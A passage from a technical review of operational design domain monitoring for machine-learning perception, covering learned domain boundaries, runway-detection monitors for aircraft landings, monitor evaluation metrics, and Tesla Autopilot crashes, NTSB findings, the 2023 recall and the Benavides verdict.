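Their most practical result is that detection was mostly no longer poor once the markings' retroreflectivity reached 120 to 150 millicandelas per square metre per lux. A road authority can measure that value and repaint the lines, and a carmaker could store it in a map, so the gate could check the lines without relying on the camera that has to detect them. The transition was less clear in rain and on sharp curves, so one threshold cannot serve for all conditions. *Operational Design Domain Requirements for Improved Performance of Lane Assistance Systems* reports a Dutch field test in which both vehicles detected lanes worst on rainy nights under streetlights, which also suggests that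 combinations of conditions matter. The study translated its findings into graded levels of service for the ODD, which fit such results better than a single boundary.

The Mobileye study's measure of success is weak because the quality rating comes from the device under test. If the camera mistakes a tar seam for a lane marking and reports high confidence, the record shows good detection, and a boundary learned from such records will include that place. These silent failures are the most important ones for a gate to prevent, and finding them requires an independent measurement of the lane's position. The boundary is also specific to one product. *Empirical Performance Evaluation of Lane Keeping Assist on Modern Production Vehicles (2025)* criticises the field for often studying a single vehicle model, even though manufacturers implement lane keeping differently.

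### A boundary from recorded conditions

Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, draw the boundary without a neural network. Their method, from the German Aerospace Center, starts with recorded conditions labelled as inside the ODD and derives the boundary from them without expert knowledge. It surrounds each recorded point with a bell-shaped function whose value αᵢ is 1 at the point and falls towards 0 with distance. The affinity of new conditions x combines all N points:

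α(x) = 1 − (1 − α₁(x)) × (1 − α₂(x)) × … × (1 − α_N(x))

Conditions count as inside the domain if α(x) reaches a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.8. A new point one standard width from its nearest record has an affinity of 0.61, so it is outside. If a second record is equally close, the affinity rises to 0.85 and the point is inside. The domain therefore includes small gaps between records but not large ones. Developers can also supply points known to be outside, and the algorithm narrows the nearby functions until the affinity at every such point is below a set limit.

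The method was tested on a component of a future collision avoidance system for aircraft, using recorded flight states. The baseline was a convex hull, the smallest shape without dents or holes that encloses all the records. When a region of flight states was defined as outside the domain, the hull still contained 54.7% of new test points from that region. The method classified 4.2% of them as inside, and only 0.55% when it was also given the region's recorded points as examples of "outside".

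The drawback was many needless rejections. Christensen and colleagues set a threshold that should reject at most 10% of new records resembling the old ones. On test points spread more widely, the boundary for the vertical component rejected about 41% of those inside the known ODD, and the boundary for the horizontal component rejected about 54%, because the records did not cover large parts of the ODD.

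Their boundary follows the density of the records, not the system's performance. They point out that it includes unsafe conditions that were recorded and excludes valid conditions that were not. The method therefore does not rely on a model's errors, but someone else must establish that the recorded conditions were safe.

### The regress argument

Christensen and colleagues exclude neural novelty detectors from their method because a learned detector needs its own training and assurance and, they argue, "would itself require another ODD". Suppose a carmaker has trained a snow classifier on daylight images from a clean camera. Its output means little at night, so the car also needs a way to recognise night, and a second classifier for that task would have limits too.

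A domain detector must work in a wider range of conditions than the function it protects, because it has to work on both sides of the domain boundary. For example, a lane-keeping network for clear weather never has to work in snow, but its detector has to recognise snow.

The chain does not have to be endless, though, because a clock and a light sensor are enough to recognise night, and engineers know how to bound the errors of both. *Operational Design Domain Monitoring and Augmentation for Autonomous Driving* (Sun, 2022) shows how a monitor can use information from outside the camera. The monitor compares observed lane markings and landmarks to a detailed map and combines the evidence in a Bayesian network, a model of how probabilities depend on each other. Earlier tests supply the chances of failure in known conditions. Slush that looks like wet asphalt would not change the map, but an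 outdated map or a wrong position could mislead the monitor.

The monitor's simplicity is a weaker reply. An engineer can verify that a program applies ten fuzzy rules correctly, but the rules can still be wrong, as the undetected hazardous misses showed. Whether the monitor has an easier task than the perception system also depends on the boundary. Telling a dark image from a bright one is easier than finding every pedestrian in an image, but telling slush from a wet road may not be, given that the novelty detectors accepted most slushy scenes.

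Additional layers also bring diminishing returns, so developers can eventually stop adding them. Suppose a classifier wrongly admits 2% of requests to switch on automation outside the domain when conditions are those it was built for, and all such requests in other conditions. If those other conditions account for 1% of out-of-domain requests, the overall false-positive rate is 2.98%. A light sensor that catches 90% of the requests in those other conditions reduces the rate to 2.08%, and even a perfect third layer for them could remove only another 0.1 percentage points. The 1% share is hard to estimate, however, because it covers conditions the developers did not plan for.

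The regress also occurs in the method that was meant to avoid it. Christensen and colleagues calculate affinity from numbers such as an aircraft's flight state, which instruments can supply. A car that used their boundary for snow on the road would need to measure the snow, most likely with a trained classifier. The argument is therefore a good reason to demand a stated domain for every learned detector and to prefer a plain sensor where one exists. It does not justify ruling out learned detectors, because some attributes can't be detected any other way.

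### Conditions nobody sampled

A boundary fitted to observed failures has no data for conditions in which nobody has driven, but the resulting ODD can still include them. For example, the ODD that Salvi and colleagues derived in 2025 permits four kinds of weather, two kinds of scene and three times of day, which makes 24 combinations. Only eight clouds predicted reliable detection, so at least 16 combinations have no prototype of their own. The snowy prototype they show is a city street in daytime, but the written ODD also permits snow on a highway at night unless one of its two exclusions applies, neither of which mentions snow.

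Small clouds are a related problem. Salvi and colleagues add a margin for sampling error, which for an observed error rate γ among n images is proportional to

√(γ(1 − γ) / n)

If a cloud contains no errors, γ and the margin are both zero, no matter how few images it contains. But ten independent images without an error are compatible with a true error rate of up to 26%, at 95% confidence. An exact binomial bound would avoid a margin of zero in such cases, and developers could use it to see which conditions need more data.

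Christensen and colleagues warn that their method carries the same risk. Supplying points from outside the domain lowers the affinity at those points, but an unsafe region without any such points may still be included in the domain. They therefore want experts to keep writing explicit exclusions.

The learned boundary can also exclude conditions that the system should handle. *From Failure to Alignment (2026)* describes a pedestrian detector that failed in fog and regularly failed to recognise children with enough confidence to trigger braking, although its detection of adults remained comparatively stable. The paper attributes the fog failures partly to an ODD that did not define its visibility assumptions closely enough, but treats the failures to recognise children as violations of a safety requirement inside the domain. An algorithm given only conditions and outcomes cannot make this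 distinction, and would exclude both fog and the presence of children from the domain.

A carmaker can reasonably switch automation off in fog, but it cannot exclude every street where a child might appear, and a car that fails to detect children could not enforce that exclusion anyway. A person therefore has to decide, for each learned exclusion, whether to narrow the ODD or fix the perception software. Otherwise developers could hide a defect from the test results by declaring the conditions that trigger it out of scope.

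### When the perception model changes

The learned boundary describes only the model version whose errors it was learned from. If an update trained on more night images makes the detector reliable on dark streets but worse under overcast skies, the old boundary will unnecessarily block automation on dark streets and still allow it under overcast skies, where the detector now fails.

Salvi and colleagues designed the fuzzy monitor to be updated when the perception model changes. Developers can run the new model on stored, annotated images, record its errors and continue training from the saved rules. This is much cheaper than driving the roads again, but the saved clouds still reflect the old model's performance, so developers would have to check that outdated evidence does not keep a condition inside the domain. They would also have to review every changed rule, or lose the benefit of rules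 that people can read.

Testing a model in new conditions still requires driving in them. The German research project behind the fuzzy monitor developed tools for testing updates in "shadow mode", where new software processes data from the car without controlling it, according to its final report, *MANNHEIM* (Klöss, Bohara and colleagues, 2025). A human can therefore drive through snow while the developers observe how the new model would have performed, including outside its ODD. But nobody has annotated the road in advance, so the developers need another way to find out what the model missed.

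Ryan and McDermid are more conservative about retraining. If it substantially changes the domain in which a model works, the surrounding safety measures have to change too, and the system's design may have to. They would retrain only when a gap is dangerous enough and no other measure deals with it better.

An update doesn't change the written ODD or a boundary drawn from the same records by Christensen and colleagues' method, so neither can be used to detect that the update has made perception worse. A carmaker can combine the two by letting the learned boundary remove conditions from the written ODD but never add any. An outdated learned boundary could then admit only conditions that the written ODD already allowed. Using the learned boundary to broaden the ODD, as in the 2024 work on the lane-change assistant, removes that protection, so each added condition would need its own tests before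 the gate admits it.

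## Monitoring a vision system that guides aircraft landings

In their landing experiment, Dario and colleagues combined a check of the written ODD, a novelty check and a check of the model's own behaviour in one system, and measured what each contributed. The trained model finds the runway in camera images during the approach, and software calculates the aircraft's position from where the runway appears in them.

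Airliners can already land automatically, but the equipment is expensive to install and maintain, and using it reduces the number of landings an airport can handle (Ducoffe, Carrere et al., 2023, *LARD*). A camera could help a crew, or eventually a single pilot, land without that equipment.

*LARD 2.0* (Bougacha, Delhomme and colleagues, 2026) divides position estimation into three stages. A detector draws a box around the runway, a second model finds the runway's corners inside the box, and a geometric calculation turns the corners into the aircraft's position. Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System*, note that misplacing the corners by more than two pixels can shift the estimated position by hundreds of metres, mostly along the flight path. Dario and colleagues tested only the detector.

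### The approach as an operational design domain

Their images come from LARD, an open dataset of runways seen during approach. Ducoffe and colleagues rendered most of it with Google Earth Studio, which let them label the runway corners automatically, and added 103 hand-labelled frames from videos of real landings.

The ODD has four conditions. The runway must have standard markings, including the "piano" of stripes near its start. The aircraft must be inside the approach cone of exactly one runway, that runway must be fully visible, and it must be clear daylight without fog or rain. The cone is defined by limits on six numbers, and Bougacha and colleagues revised these limits for the second version of the dataset.

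| Limit | LARD (2023) | LARD 2.0 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the runway | 0.15 to 5.6 km | 0.28 to 6 km |
| Sideways angle from the centreline | Up to 4° | Up to 3° |
| Angle of the descent path | 2.2° to 3.8° | 1.8° to 5.2° |
| Pitch | 8° nose-down to level | 15° nose-down to 5° nose-up |
| Roll | Up to 10° | Up to 30° far out, 10° close in |
| Yaw relative to the runway | Up to 10° | Up to 24° far out, 18.5° close in |

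The versions of the ODD measure distances and angles from slightly different points, but some differences between them are too large for the choice of point to matter. For example, an aircraft five kilometres out and banked at 20° is outside the first ODD but can be inside the second.

Bougacha and colleagues also found that the first version included unrealistic landings and covered only airports with one runway, although airports with two or more handle 80% of commercial air traffic. Their new version has about 110,000 images from 260 airports and five sources. Both versions cover only good weather. With parallel runways, an aircraft can be inside the ODD for one runway and outside it for another, so a monitor needs the crew's choice of runway as an input.

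### What the three monitors check

The ODD monitor compares the aircraft's position and attitude with the permitted cone. Its rules are simple enough for engineers to verify. But it does not use the image, so it misses fog, a dirty lens and any mistake the model makes from a permitted position. It can also reject images that the model would have handled. A detector that Bougacha and colleagues trained only on runways inside their ODD still found about 57% of the runways in a band just outside it.

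The out-of-distribution monitor checks each image before the model processes it. It measures brightness, saturation, entropy (here, how varied the grey levels are) and the number of edges, and rejects the image if any of the four is extreme compared with the training images. This can detect fog or a faulty camera, but probably not a truck on the runway, which barely changes the four measurements. It also cannot detect the model's mistakes on images that look ordinary.

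Even a much better novelty detector would miss such mistakes. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* simulated a perfect novelty detector for image classifiers. In most tests with unfamiliar kinds of object, the detector missed more than 7% of the classifier's errors, because the classifier also made errors on familiar images. It missed a larger share when the unfamiliar images were blurred, brightened or deliberately manipulated.

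Dario and colleagues call their last type "out-of-model-scope" monitoring. It covers any check of the model's outputs or internal values, called an "output monitor" below. For each runway the model detects, their monitor checks the values in the layer just before the output. During training, it records the ranges of those values for groups of correct detections, and later rejects any detection whose values fall outside every group's ranges. It can catch a mistake on an ordinary image, but not a mistake whose values resemble those of a correct detection.

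The three monitors work in series. The ODD monitor checks each image first, followed by the out-of-distribution monitor. If both accept the image, the model processes it and the output monitor checks the result. The system discards the image after a rejection at any stage.

### Results on ordinary images

The runway detector was YOLOv5-n, a small model suited to onboard computers. Dario and colleagues trained it on 6,410 synthetic images of 22 runways and tested it on 2,212 synthetic images of 79 other runways. They counted an image as wrong if the model missed the runway, drew an extra box, or drew a box whose intersection over union with the true box was below 0.7.

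By that standard, the model was wrong on 20.2% of the images. The true figure may be slightly higher, because each image contained exactly one runway and the model found only 78.1% of them, which implies errors on at least 21.9% of the images.

Here, a false positive means the monitor accepted an image the model got wrong, and a false negative means it rejected an image the model got right. The first three columns of figures in the table below are shares of all test images, and the last is calculated from them.

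| Monitors | Errors caught | Errors accepted | Needless rejections | Error rate among accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20.2% | 0% | 20.2% |
| ODD | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% | 19.6% |
| Out-of-distribution | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% | 19.9% |
| Output | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% | 18.1% |
| ODD and out-of-distribution | 7.4% | 12.7% | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| ODD and output | 7.4% | 12.7% | 20.3% | 17.6% |
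| Out-of-distribution and output | 7.1% | 13.1% | 20.2% | 18.0% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% | 17.7% |

Together the monitors caught almost half of the errors, but they discarded 41% of all images to do so. The error rate on the images they accepted was 17.7%, only slightly lower than the 20.2% on all images.

The ODD monitor and the out-of-distribution monitor did little better than discarding images at random. The ODD monitor rejected 23% of the images the model got wrong and 20% of those it got right, while the out-of-distribution monitor rejected 20% and 19%. The output monitor was more selective, rejecting 20% of the images the model got wrong and 8% of those it got right.

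The three monitors reject different images, but the results do not show that each is good at finding a particular kind of error. Dario and colleagues conclude that the monitors complement each other, because their combined gain is close to the sum of their separate gains. Monitors that rejected images independently at random would also overlap little. If each monitor caught errors independently at its measured rate, the three together would catch about 51% of errors, and the real monitors caught 48%.

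An ODD check can help much more when its limits exclude conditions where the model performs poorly. Torens, Jünger and colleagues (2025), in *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components*, flew a drone with a model that detects people on an air-taxi landing site. The ODD allowed heights of 20 to 50 metres, speeds up to 10 m/s and a camera within 10° of vertical. Over all flights, 74% of the model's detections were correct and it found 51% of the people. Inside the ODD, these figures rose to 96% and 87%.

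The test design partly explains the contrast. Torens and colleagues deliberately flew at 80 metres, where a person covers few pixels, and tilted the camera by 45°. The landing images outside the cone may have been much closer to its edge. The drone results also come from 587 labelled images of mannequins at one airfield.

### Fog, blur and noise

In a second experiment, Dario and colleagues added five kinds of artificial damage to the test images, each at three strengths. This did not change the aircraft's recorded position, so the ODD monitor could not detect any of the damage. The table gives some of the results as rates.

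| Damage | Model wrong | Wrong images accepted by out-of-distribution monitor | Right images rejected by out-of-distribution monitor | Wrong images accepted by output monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light fog | 24% | 63% | 41% | 79% |
| Medium fog | 26% | 24% | 79% | 78% |
| Heavy fog | 29% | 4% | 94% | 73% |
| Medium frosted blur | 39% | 85% | 22% | 84% |
| Heavy noise | 82% | 0% | 100% | 94% |

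The out-of-distribution monitor did well in heavy fog and noise because it rejected nearly every image. Medium-strength frosted blur almost doubled the model's error rate, but the monitor rejected only 19% of the blurred images, the same share as for undamaged images. The blur evidently left the four measured properties within their usual ranges.

A different kind of blur was easy to detect in the drone flights. Torens and colleagues stuck three layers of transparent tape over the lens, and the edge measure alone separated every blurred image from the images taken on flights inside the ODD. Brightness, saturation and entropy hardly changed. A developer who tested only with tape could have wrongly concluded that the edge measure detects blur in general.

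The output monitor failed most often when the model did. In heavy noise, it accepted 94% of the images the model got wrong. It relies on the model's internal values, which the noise also disturbs. It may also have had little to check, because a monitor that examines detected runways can't assess an image in which the model finds none.

The written ODD excludes fog, so a gate that enforces it should reject every foggy image. Accepting one is a false positive even if the model finds the runway. The out-of-distribution monitor accepted 60% of all images in light fog, 21% in medium fog and 5% in heavy fog. Many rejections that Dario and colleagues count as needless were correct under the ODD. The output monitor accepted 83% of images in heavy fog, so it is a poor fog detector, although the model was right on most of them.

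Valentin and colleagues tried to check more directly whether a model has detected the image features its task requires. They broke the internal values of a corner-finding model into 512 recurring patterns. They called a pattern "content" if it was about equally common in four image sources, and "style" if it was concentrated in some of them. Content patterns included runway edges and threshold markings. A simple classifier that checked for 34 of the patterns separated usable images from unusable ones with an AUROC of 0.96.

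The unusable images were crops that contained none of the runway's corners. The test therefore shows that the monitor can recognise when the runway is missing, but not that it can detect when the model has misplaced the corners of a visible runway, which is more dangerous for a landing aircraft.

### Scoring a monitor by its effect on the whole system

Overall accuracy is a poor measure here, as it was for the snow classifier. On ordinary test images, the three monitors together were right 58.4% of the time, whereas accepting every image would have been right 79.8% of the time.

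*Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* proposes three measures instead, which Dario and colleagues used in simplified form. Let S be the average safety score of the whole system over the situations it meets, and M its average score for getting its job done:

Safety gain = S(with monitor) − S(without monitor)

Residual hazard = S(with perfect perception) − S(with monitor)

Availability cost = M(without monitor) − M(with monitor)

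The safety gain plus the residual hazard equals the system's hazard without a monitor. Developers choose the scores to suit the system, for instance by subtracting a point for every moment a car spends in a collision.

Mistakes can then be weighted by the harm they do. Suppose a landing system makes 100 errors in 1,000 images. Ninety are slightly misplaced boxes that later stages can correct, each with a hazard of 1. The other ten place the runway on a nearby road, each with a hazard of 100. The total hazard is 1,090. Monitor A catches 80 of the small errors and two of the large ones, and needlessly rejects 20 images. Monitor B catches 20 small errors and nine large ones, and needlessly rejects 50 images.

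| | Right verdicts | Hazard removed | Hazard left | Availability lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor A | 96.2% | 280 | 810 | 2% |
| Monitor B | 87.9% | 920 | 170 | 5% |

Monitor A is the better classifier but leaves almost five times as much hazard. Dario and colleagues gave every error the same weight in their landing experiment, so their "residual hazard" is a count of wrong images, in which a box that is slightly too large counts as much as a runway in the wrong place.

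Simulation can give more realistic scores. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* describes studies that run the same scenarios with and without a monitor and compare the outcomes. *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* did this for a car whose emergency braking depended on a pedestrian detector. The monitor removed about three-quarters of the hazard and reduced availability by only 6.5% when scored on the detector's errors, but when scored on collisions, it prevented half of them and reduced availability by 80%. Every alarm stopped the simulated car for the rest of the run, so one false alarm ended the trip.

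Needless rejections can also be dangerous. The same work tested a drone that had to pick an emergency landing spot, with a monitor that could veto unsafe choices. The monitor removed 80% of the hazard when candidate spots were assessed one at a time, but about a third when the measure was where the drone finally came down. When the monitor vetoed every candidate, the drone stopped its motors and opened a parachute wherever it was, even if one of the rejected spots had been safe.

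### From runways to roads

The three measures are easy to apply to cars, and Salvi and colleagues used them to score their fuzzy monitor on street images. A car can also use three separate monitors to check its map position and speed, the look of the image, and the outputs of its perception software. A developer can then see which kinds of failure have no monitor.

The approach cone is harder to adapt for cars. A landing aircraft follows a narrow path towards a single runway with standardised markings, and its instruments measure all six numbers that define the cone. On a road, a map and a speedometer cover only part of the ODD, and the car must also handle pedestrians, roadworks and other traffic. Weather is as much of a problem for the aircraft as for the car.

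Aviation can also rely more than driving can on the people who take over. In the drone system, a warning light comes on when the monitor rejects images, a counter shows how many it has rejected in the past 30 seconds, and the pilot can still see the camera picture. Torens and colleagues expect pilots to be trained to handle exits from the ODD, and suggest several levels of warning before the limit is reached. A car's owner may have no such training and only seconds to respond.

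After rejecting an approach, a crew usually still has options, such as trying again or landing elsewhere. It has fewer options near the ground or when fuel is low, so the harm from a needless rejection changes during the flight. A threshold based on the harm from errors, like the one for the imaginary car, would have to change too. Dario and colleagues scored each image separately, so their figures do not show how often the monitors would interrupt a complete landing.

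Certification requires a much higher standard of safety than any of these experiments demonstrated. Valentin and colleagues cite a target for large aircraft of at most one catastrophic failure condition per billion flight hours. By the calculation used for the carmaker's trials, showing that a system meets this target through testing alone would take about three billion hours without such a failure. Certification therefore also requires evidence about how engineers specified and built the system. In draft guidance, the European regulator asks developers to monitor whether a learned component's inputs stay within the range and distribution for which its performance is assured, and whether its outputs stay within set limits.

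Dario and colleagues consider their monitors' availability too low for safety-critical use. SAE International's standard would not stop a carmaker from selling a driver assistance feature with a similar monitor, though a law or a regulator might.

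## Tesla Autopilot on roads it was not designed for, and limits set by maps

Tesla's Autopilot had a written ODD but no gate to enforce it. The driver assistance system combines cruise control that keeps a distance from the vehicle ahead with Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane. Tesla's manual restricted Autopilot to limited-access highways with no cross traffic, but drivers could switch it on wherever the software detected adequate lane markings.

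Two drivers died in Florida after switching on Tesla Autopilot on roads that trucks could cross. The software did not restrict activation by road type, so the crashes did not result from a detector misjudging the road. They are therefore evidence of the harm that can follow when automation is used outside its operational design domain, but not of how often classifiers err.

### Two trucks crossing the highway

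On 7 May 2016, near Williston, a truck turned left across US Highway 27A in front of a Tesla Model S. The car passed under the semitrailer, which sheared off its roof. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the trip from the car's data. According to its report, *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017), the driver had used Autopilot for 37 of the trip's 41 minutes, and the system detected his hands on the wheel for 25 seconds of that time. He had last switched Autosteer on about six minutes before the crash, on a stretch without a median. The road crests about 1,130 feet before the intersection, roughly ten seconds away at his speed, and the NTSB concluded that either driver had time to prevent the crash.

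The second crash happened before dawn on 1 March 2019 in Delray Beach, when a Tesla Model 3 hit a truck that was leaving a farm and crossing US 441. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer* (2020), the driver had switched Autosteer on 9.9 seconds before the impact, about 1,000 feet from the truck. The system gave no hands-off warning because, at that speed, the first warning came after about 25 seconds without hands detected on the wheel.

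| | Williston, 2016 | Delray Beach, 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Road | Rural, four lanes, median, intersections and driveways | Urban, four lanes, median, 34 side roads and driveways in five miles |
| Car's speed | 74 mph (limit 65) | 69 mph (limit 55) |
| Autosteer active before impact | About 6 minutes | 9.9 seconds |
| Hands on the wheel | 25 seconds in 37 minutes of Autopilot use | None detected in the last 7.7 seconds |
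| Warnings to hold the wheel | Seven visual alerts during the trip, six followed by a chime | None |
| Braking or evasive steering | None | None |

Neither car reacted to the truck. Tesla had not designed the collision warning or the automatic emergency braking for crossing traffic, and the NTSB found in 2017 that Level 2 systems in general could not reliably detect and respond to it. The manual's restriction therefore matched a real limit of the software. At Delray Beach the weather was clear and the road dry, so a camera classifier checking for rain or missing lane markings would not have blocked Autopilot.

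The NTSB found that the probable cause of both the Williston and Delray Beach crashes was the truck driver's failure to yield, combined with the car driver's inattention due to overreliance on automation. For Williston, it cited the car's design as a contributing factor because it let the driver disengage for long periods and use the automation in ways that went against Tesla's guidance. For Delray Beach, it also cited Tesla's failure to limit the system to the conditions it was designed for.

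An unassisted driver might have hit either truck too, since both truck drivers failed to yield and both cars were speeding. The link to automation is harder to establish in the Delray Beach crash, where Autosteer had been on for less than ten seconds. The NTSB inferred from the lack of steering input that the driver was relying too much on the automation, and judged that an attentive driver would have seen the truck in time.

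### The board's recommendation and Tesla's answer

After the Williston crash, the NTSB recommended that Tesla and five other manufacturers "incorporate system safeguards that limit use" of systems like Autopilot to the conditions they were designed for. It also asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety, to develop a way to verify those safeguards. NHTSA replied that it had no plans to develop a specific method and would act if it found a trend of safety defects. By January 2020, the NTSB had rated the other five manufacturers' responses acceptable, but Tesla had not officially responded.

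When the NTSB investigated a fatal 2018 crash in Mountain View, California, Tesla argued that ODD limits do not apply to Level 2 systems because "the driver determines the acceptable operating environment". It said drivers could safely use Autopilot on divided and undivided roads as long as they stayed attentive and ready to take control.

The SAE standard lets the driver decide when to use a Level 2 feature, but the feature still has an operational design domain (ODD). Tesla printed Autopilot's limits in its manual, and those limits exist whether or not the car enforces them.

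The NTSB argues that systems should enforce their ODD because drivers are poor at monitoring automation for long periods and many do not fully understand its limits. Level 2 systems also have more design limits than higher levels, so the NTSB considers the ODD as important for them as for higher levels. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety had already urged in 2016 that systems enforce their own ODD instead of relying on users.

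A driver could easily misread the written limit in the 2016 manual. One passage restricted Autosteer to "highways and limited-access roads", while another restricted it to freeways and highways with entry and exit ramps. A driver on US Highway 27A could reasonably believe that the first passage allowed Autosteer there, although the second did not.

### The recall and the query into its remedy

NHTSA later examined 956 reported crashes of Teslas with Autopilot (*Autopilot System Driver Controls*, 2024). It set aside 489 for reasons such as missing data or another driver's fault and sorted the other 467 into three groups. In 211, the front of the Tesla struck something that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or hit less hard. In 145, the car left a slippery road, and in 111 it left the road after the driver had inadvertently switched Autosteer off. NHTSA found at least 13 fatal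 crashes in which foreseeable misuse apparently played a role. The groups do not separate roads inside the ODD from roads outside it, so these figures do not show how many crashes were like those in Florida.

In December 2023 Tesla recalled all 2,031,220 US vehicles with Autopilot, conceding that its controls "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse". NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024) lists five problems that the recall's software update addressed, including that drivers could engage Autopilot off the highway. The update made attention checks stricter when the car approached traffic controls there, but did not block Autopilot. According to the recall notice, as quoted by Teslarati, the update would also add checks during use "outside controlled access highways", which implies that drivers may continue to use Autopilot there.

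These measures would not have applied equally to the Florida crashes. Through traffic on that part of US 441 had no signals, so a check triggered by traffic controls might not have started before the car reached the farm driveway. The update's closer monitoring just after activation is more relevant to the Delray Beach crash. The update also enlarged some warnings, introduced a one-week suspension for repeated inattention and added a simpler way to switch Autopilot on. These changes are all meant to improve supervision, and none checks whether the road is suitable.

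NHTSA opened a query into the remedy in April 2024. Its notice, *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024), lists "usage in environments the system is not designed for" among the issues. By then NHTSA knew of 20 crashes in updated cars. With the cabin camera obscured, its testers found no difference between the old and new software in when warnings began. The 20 crashes cannot show whether the update reduced the crash rate, which also depends on how far people drove. NHTSA asked Tesla for mileage with and without Autopilot, but the categories in its letter do not separate highways from other roads.

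By January 2026, Tesla had updated 2,007,492 vehicles, or 98.8% of the total, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). NHTSA does not appear to have published a decision on whether the update works.

### The Benavides verdict

A jury considered Tesla's responsibility for a third Florida crash, in Key Largo in April 2019. George McGee was driving a Model S with Autopilot when he bent down to look for a dropped phone. According to Insurance Journal (2026), the car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV and the two people standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and severely injuring Dillon Angulo. The intersection was not on a limited-access highway, the type of road described in Tesla's manual.

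On 1 August 2025 the jury returned a $243 million verdict against Tesla, the law firm Hanson Bridgett reports in *Tesla's "Nuclear" Verdict* (2025). The jurors held Tesla 33% responsible for the crash, according to Claims Journal (2026). In February 2026 the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict, and Tesla appealed.

The verdict does not establish that carmakers must install a gate. The case also concerned how Tesla had presented Autopilot. Before the trial, Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* discussed a staged promotional video whose caption said the person in the driver's seat was there only for legal reasons. The jurors gave a single percentage for Tesla's responsibility, which does not show how much they attributed to marketing, weak driver monitoring or the absence of a road restriction.

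The appeal could still affect how much carmakers risk by omitting such a restriction. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026) summarises a brief by business groups, who argue that the verdict wrongly extends product liability to a duty to adopt "non-standard automotive features". A road restriction could count as such a feature. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) also filed a brief for Tesla. The appeal was pending in July 2026, and the court does not appear to have ruled since.

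Other cases may leave the issue open. *Tesla settles fatal Autopilot fire truck lawsuit, avoiding jury trial* (Lambert, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Tesla settled a lawsuit over a fatal 2023 crash into a parked fire truck, so no jury will decide it. Electrek also notes that a Florida bill to limit the liability of companies that make advanced driving systems died in committee in March.

### How often drivers leave the design domain

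We cannot tell from crashes and lawsuits how common such use is, and no study cited here gives a reliable rate. The closest evidence comes from naturalistic studies, in which researchers record people's ordinary driving over weeks or months. Safe-D's *Characterizing Level 2 Automation in a Naturalistic Driving Fleet* used 47 vehicles and found that most Level 2 use was on motorways, as designers expected. A substantial minority could still have been on other roads, and a motorway in heavy rain may also be outside the ODD.

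*Real-World Use of Automated Driving Systems and their Safety Consequences* reports a higher figure. It followed 50 people driving their own cars for 12 months. Partial automation was active in 47 of 235 safety-critical events, and drivers were misusing it in 57% of those 47. But the 57% doesn't measure how often drivers use automation outside the ODD, because misuse included doing other tasks and taking hands off the wheel as well as using the automation off the highway, and because misuse is probably more common in safety-critical events than in ordinary driving.

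Drivers seem to exercise some judgement about when to use automation. In a study by the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety (2023), they used Level 2 automation more than 70% of the time over six to eight weeks, but less often when driving was more demanding. This partly supports Tesla's reliance on the driver. But drivers' judgement offers less protection on a road like US 441, which could look undemanding until a truck pulled out.

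### Permission from a map

Tesla could have roughly restricted where drivers could turn on Autopilot, using data its cars already used in 2016. The software took road classes from a commercial digital map and labeled each road "preferred" or "non-preferred", but used the label only to limit speed. On State Road 24, which had no median, the Williston driver could go no more than 5 mph over the limit, while on US 27A the system would have allowed 90 mph.

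Allowing Autopilot to activate only on "preferred" roads would not have prevented the Williston crash, because it happened on a preferred road. A median separates opposing traffic but does not stop vehicles from crossing. Access control, which limits entry and exit to ramps, is the attribute that matches the manual. Both crashes happened on principal arterials, which can have driveways and level intersections. Allowing activation only on roads with fully controlled access would have kept Autopilot off at both sites.

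Map-based limits can work in two stages. A server divides the road network into short sections, compares each section's attributes with the written ODD and labels it as allowed or prohibited. It can also withdraw permission when it receives a report of roadworks or a closure. The car downloads the labels, determines which section it is on and keeps automation off if that section is prohibited or missing, or if the data have expired. On an allowed section, the car uses its own sensors to check conditions such as lane markings, weather and speed, and enables automation only if these checks pass.

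The map also shows where the last allowed section ends. If a handover takes ten seconds and the car is travelling at 110 km/h, the gate can request it about 300 metres before that point. A camera that had to recognise the first intersection would often give much less notice.

Several production systems use maps in this way, with different limits. General Motors launched Super Cruise in 2017 as a hands-free Level 2 system that works only on highways the company has mapped. Ford's BlueCruise allows hands-free driving only on approved sections of divided highway, but drivers can still use lane centring elsewhere with their hands on the wheel, including on roads with crossing traffic. Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot, a Level 3 system, was limited to approved motorway sections and also used sensors to check conditions, including moisture on the road.

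A map restriction is only as strict as the ODD it enforces. In 2022 General Motors announced that it would extend Super Cruise to some undivided highways. A car using the system there is inside its mapped domain, so its safety depends on whether the company has shown that the system and its driver can handle those roads.

### What a map leaves out

Weather is the largest omission from map-based limits. A map that permits automation on a freeway section will still permit it in a downpour unless the system also receives current weather data, and a regional forecast may miss a local shower or a patch of ice. In NHTSA's analysis, slippery roads accounted for 145 of the 467 relevant crashes, or 31%. A map of road types would not have prevented those that happened on permitted highways. The car needs other checks for such conditions, such as Tesla's attempt to detect degraded camera visibility.

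Map entries also become outdated. A road crew can open a temporary crossing in the median within an hour, while the map correction may take days to reach the car. If a section becomes unsuitable once every 1,000 days on average and the server takes seven days to withdraw permission, the permission is wrong about 0.7% of the time. Reducing the delay to one hour would lower this to about 0.004%, but only if someone reports the roadworks.

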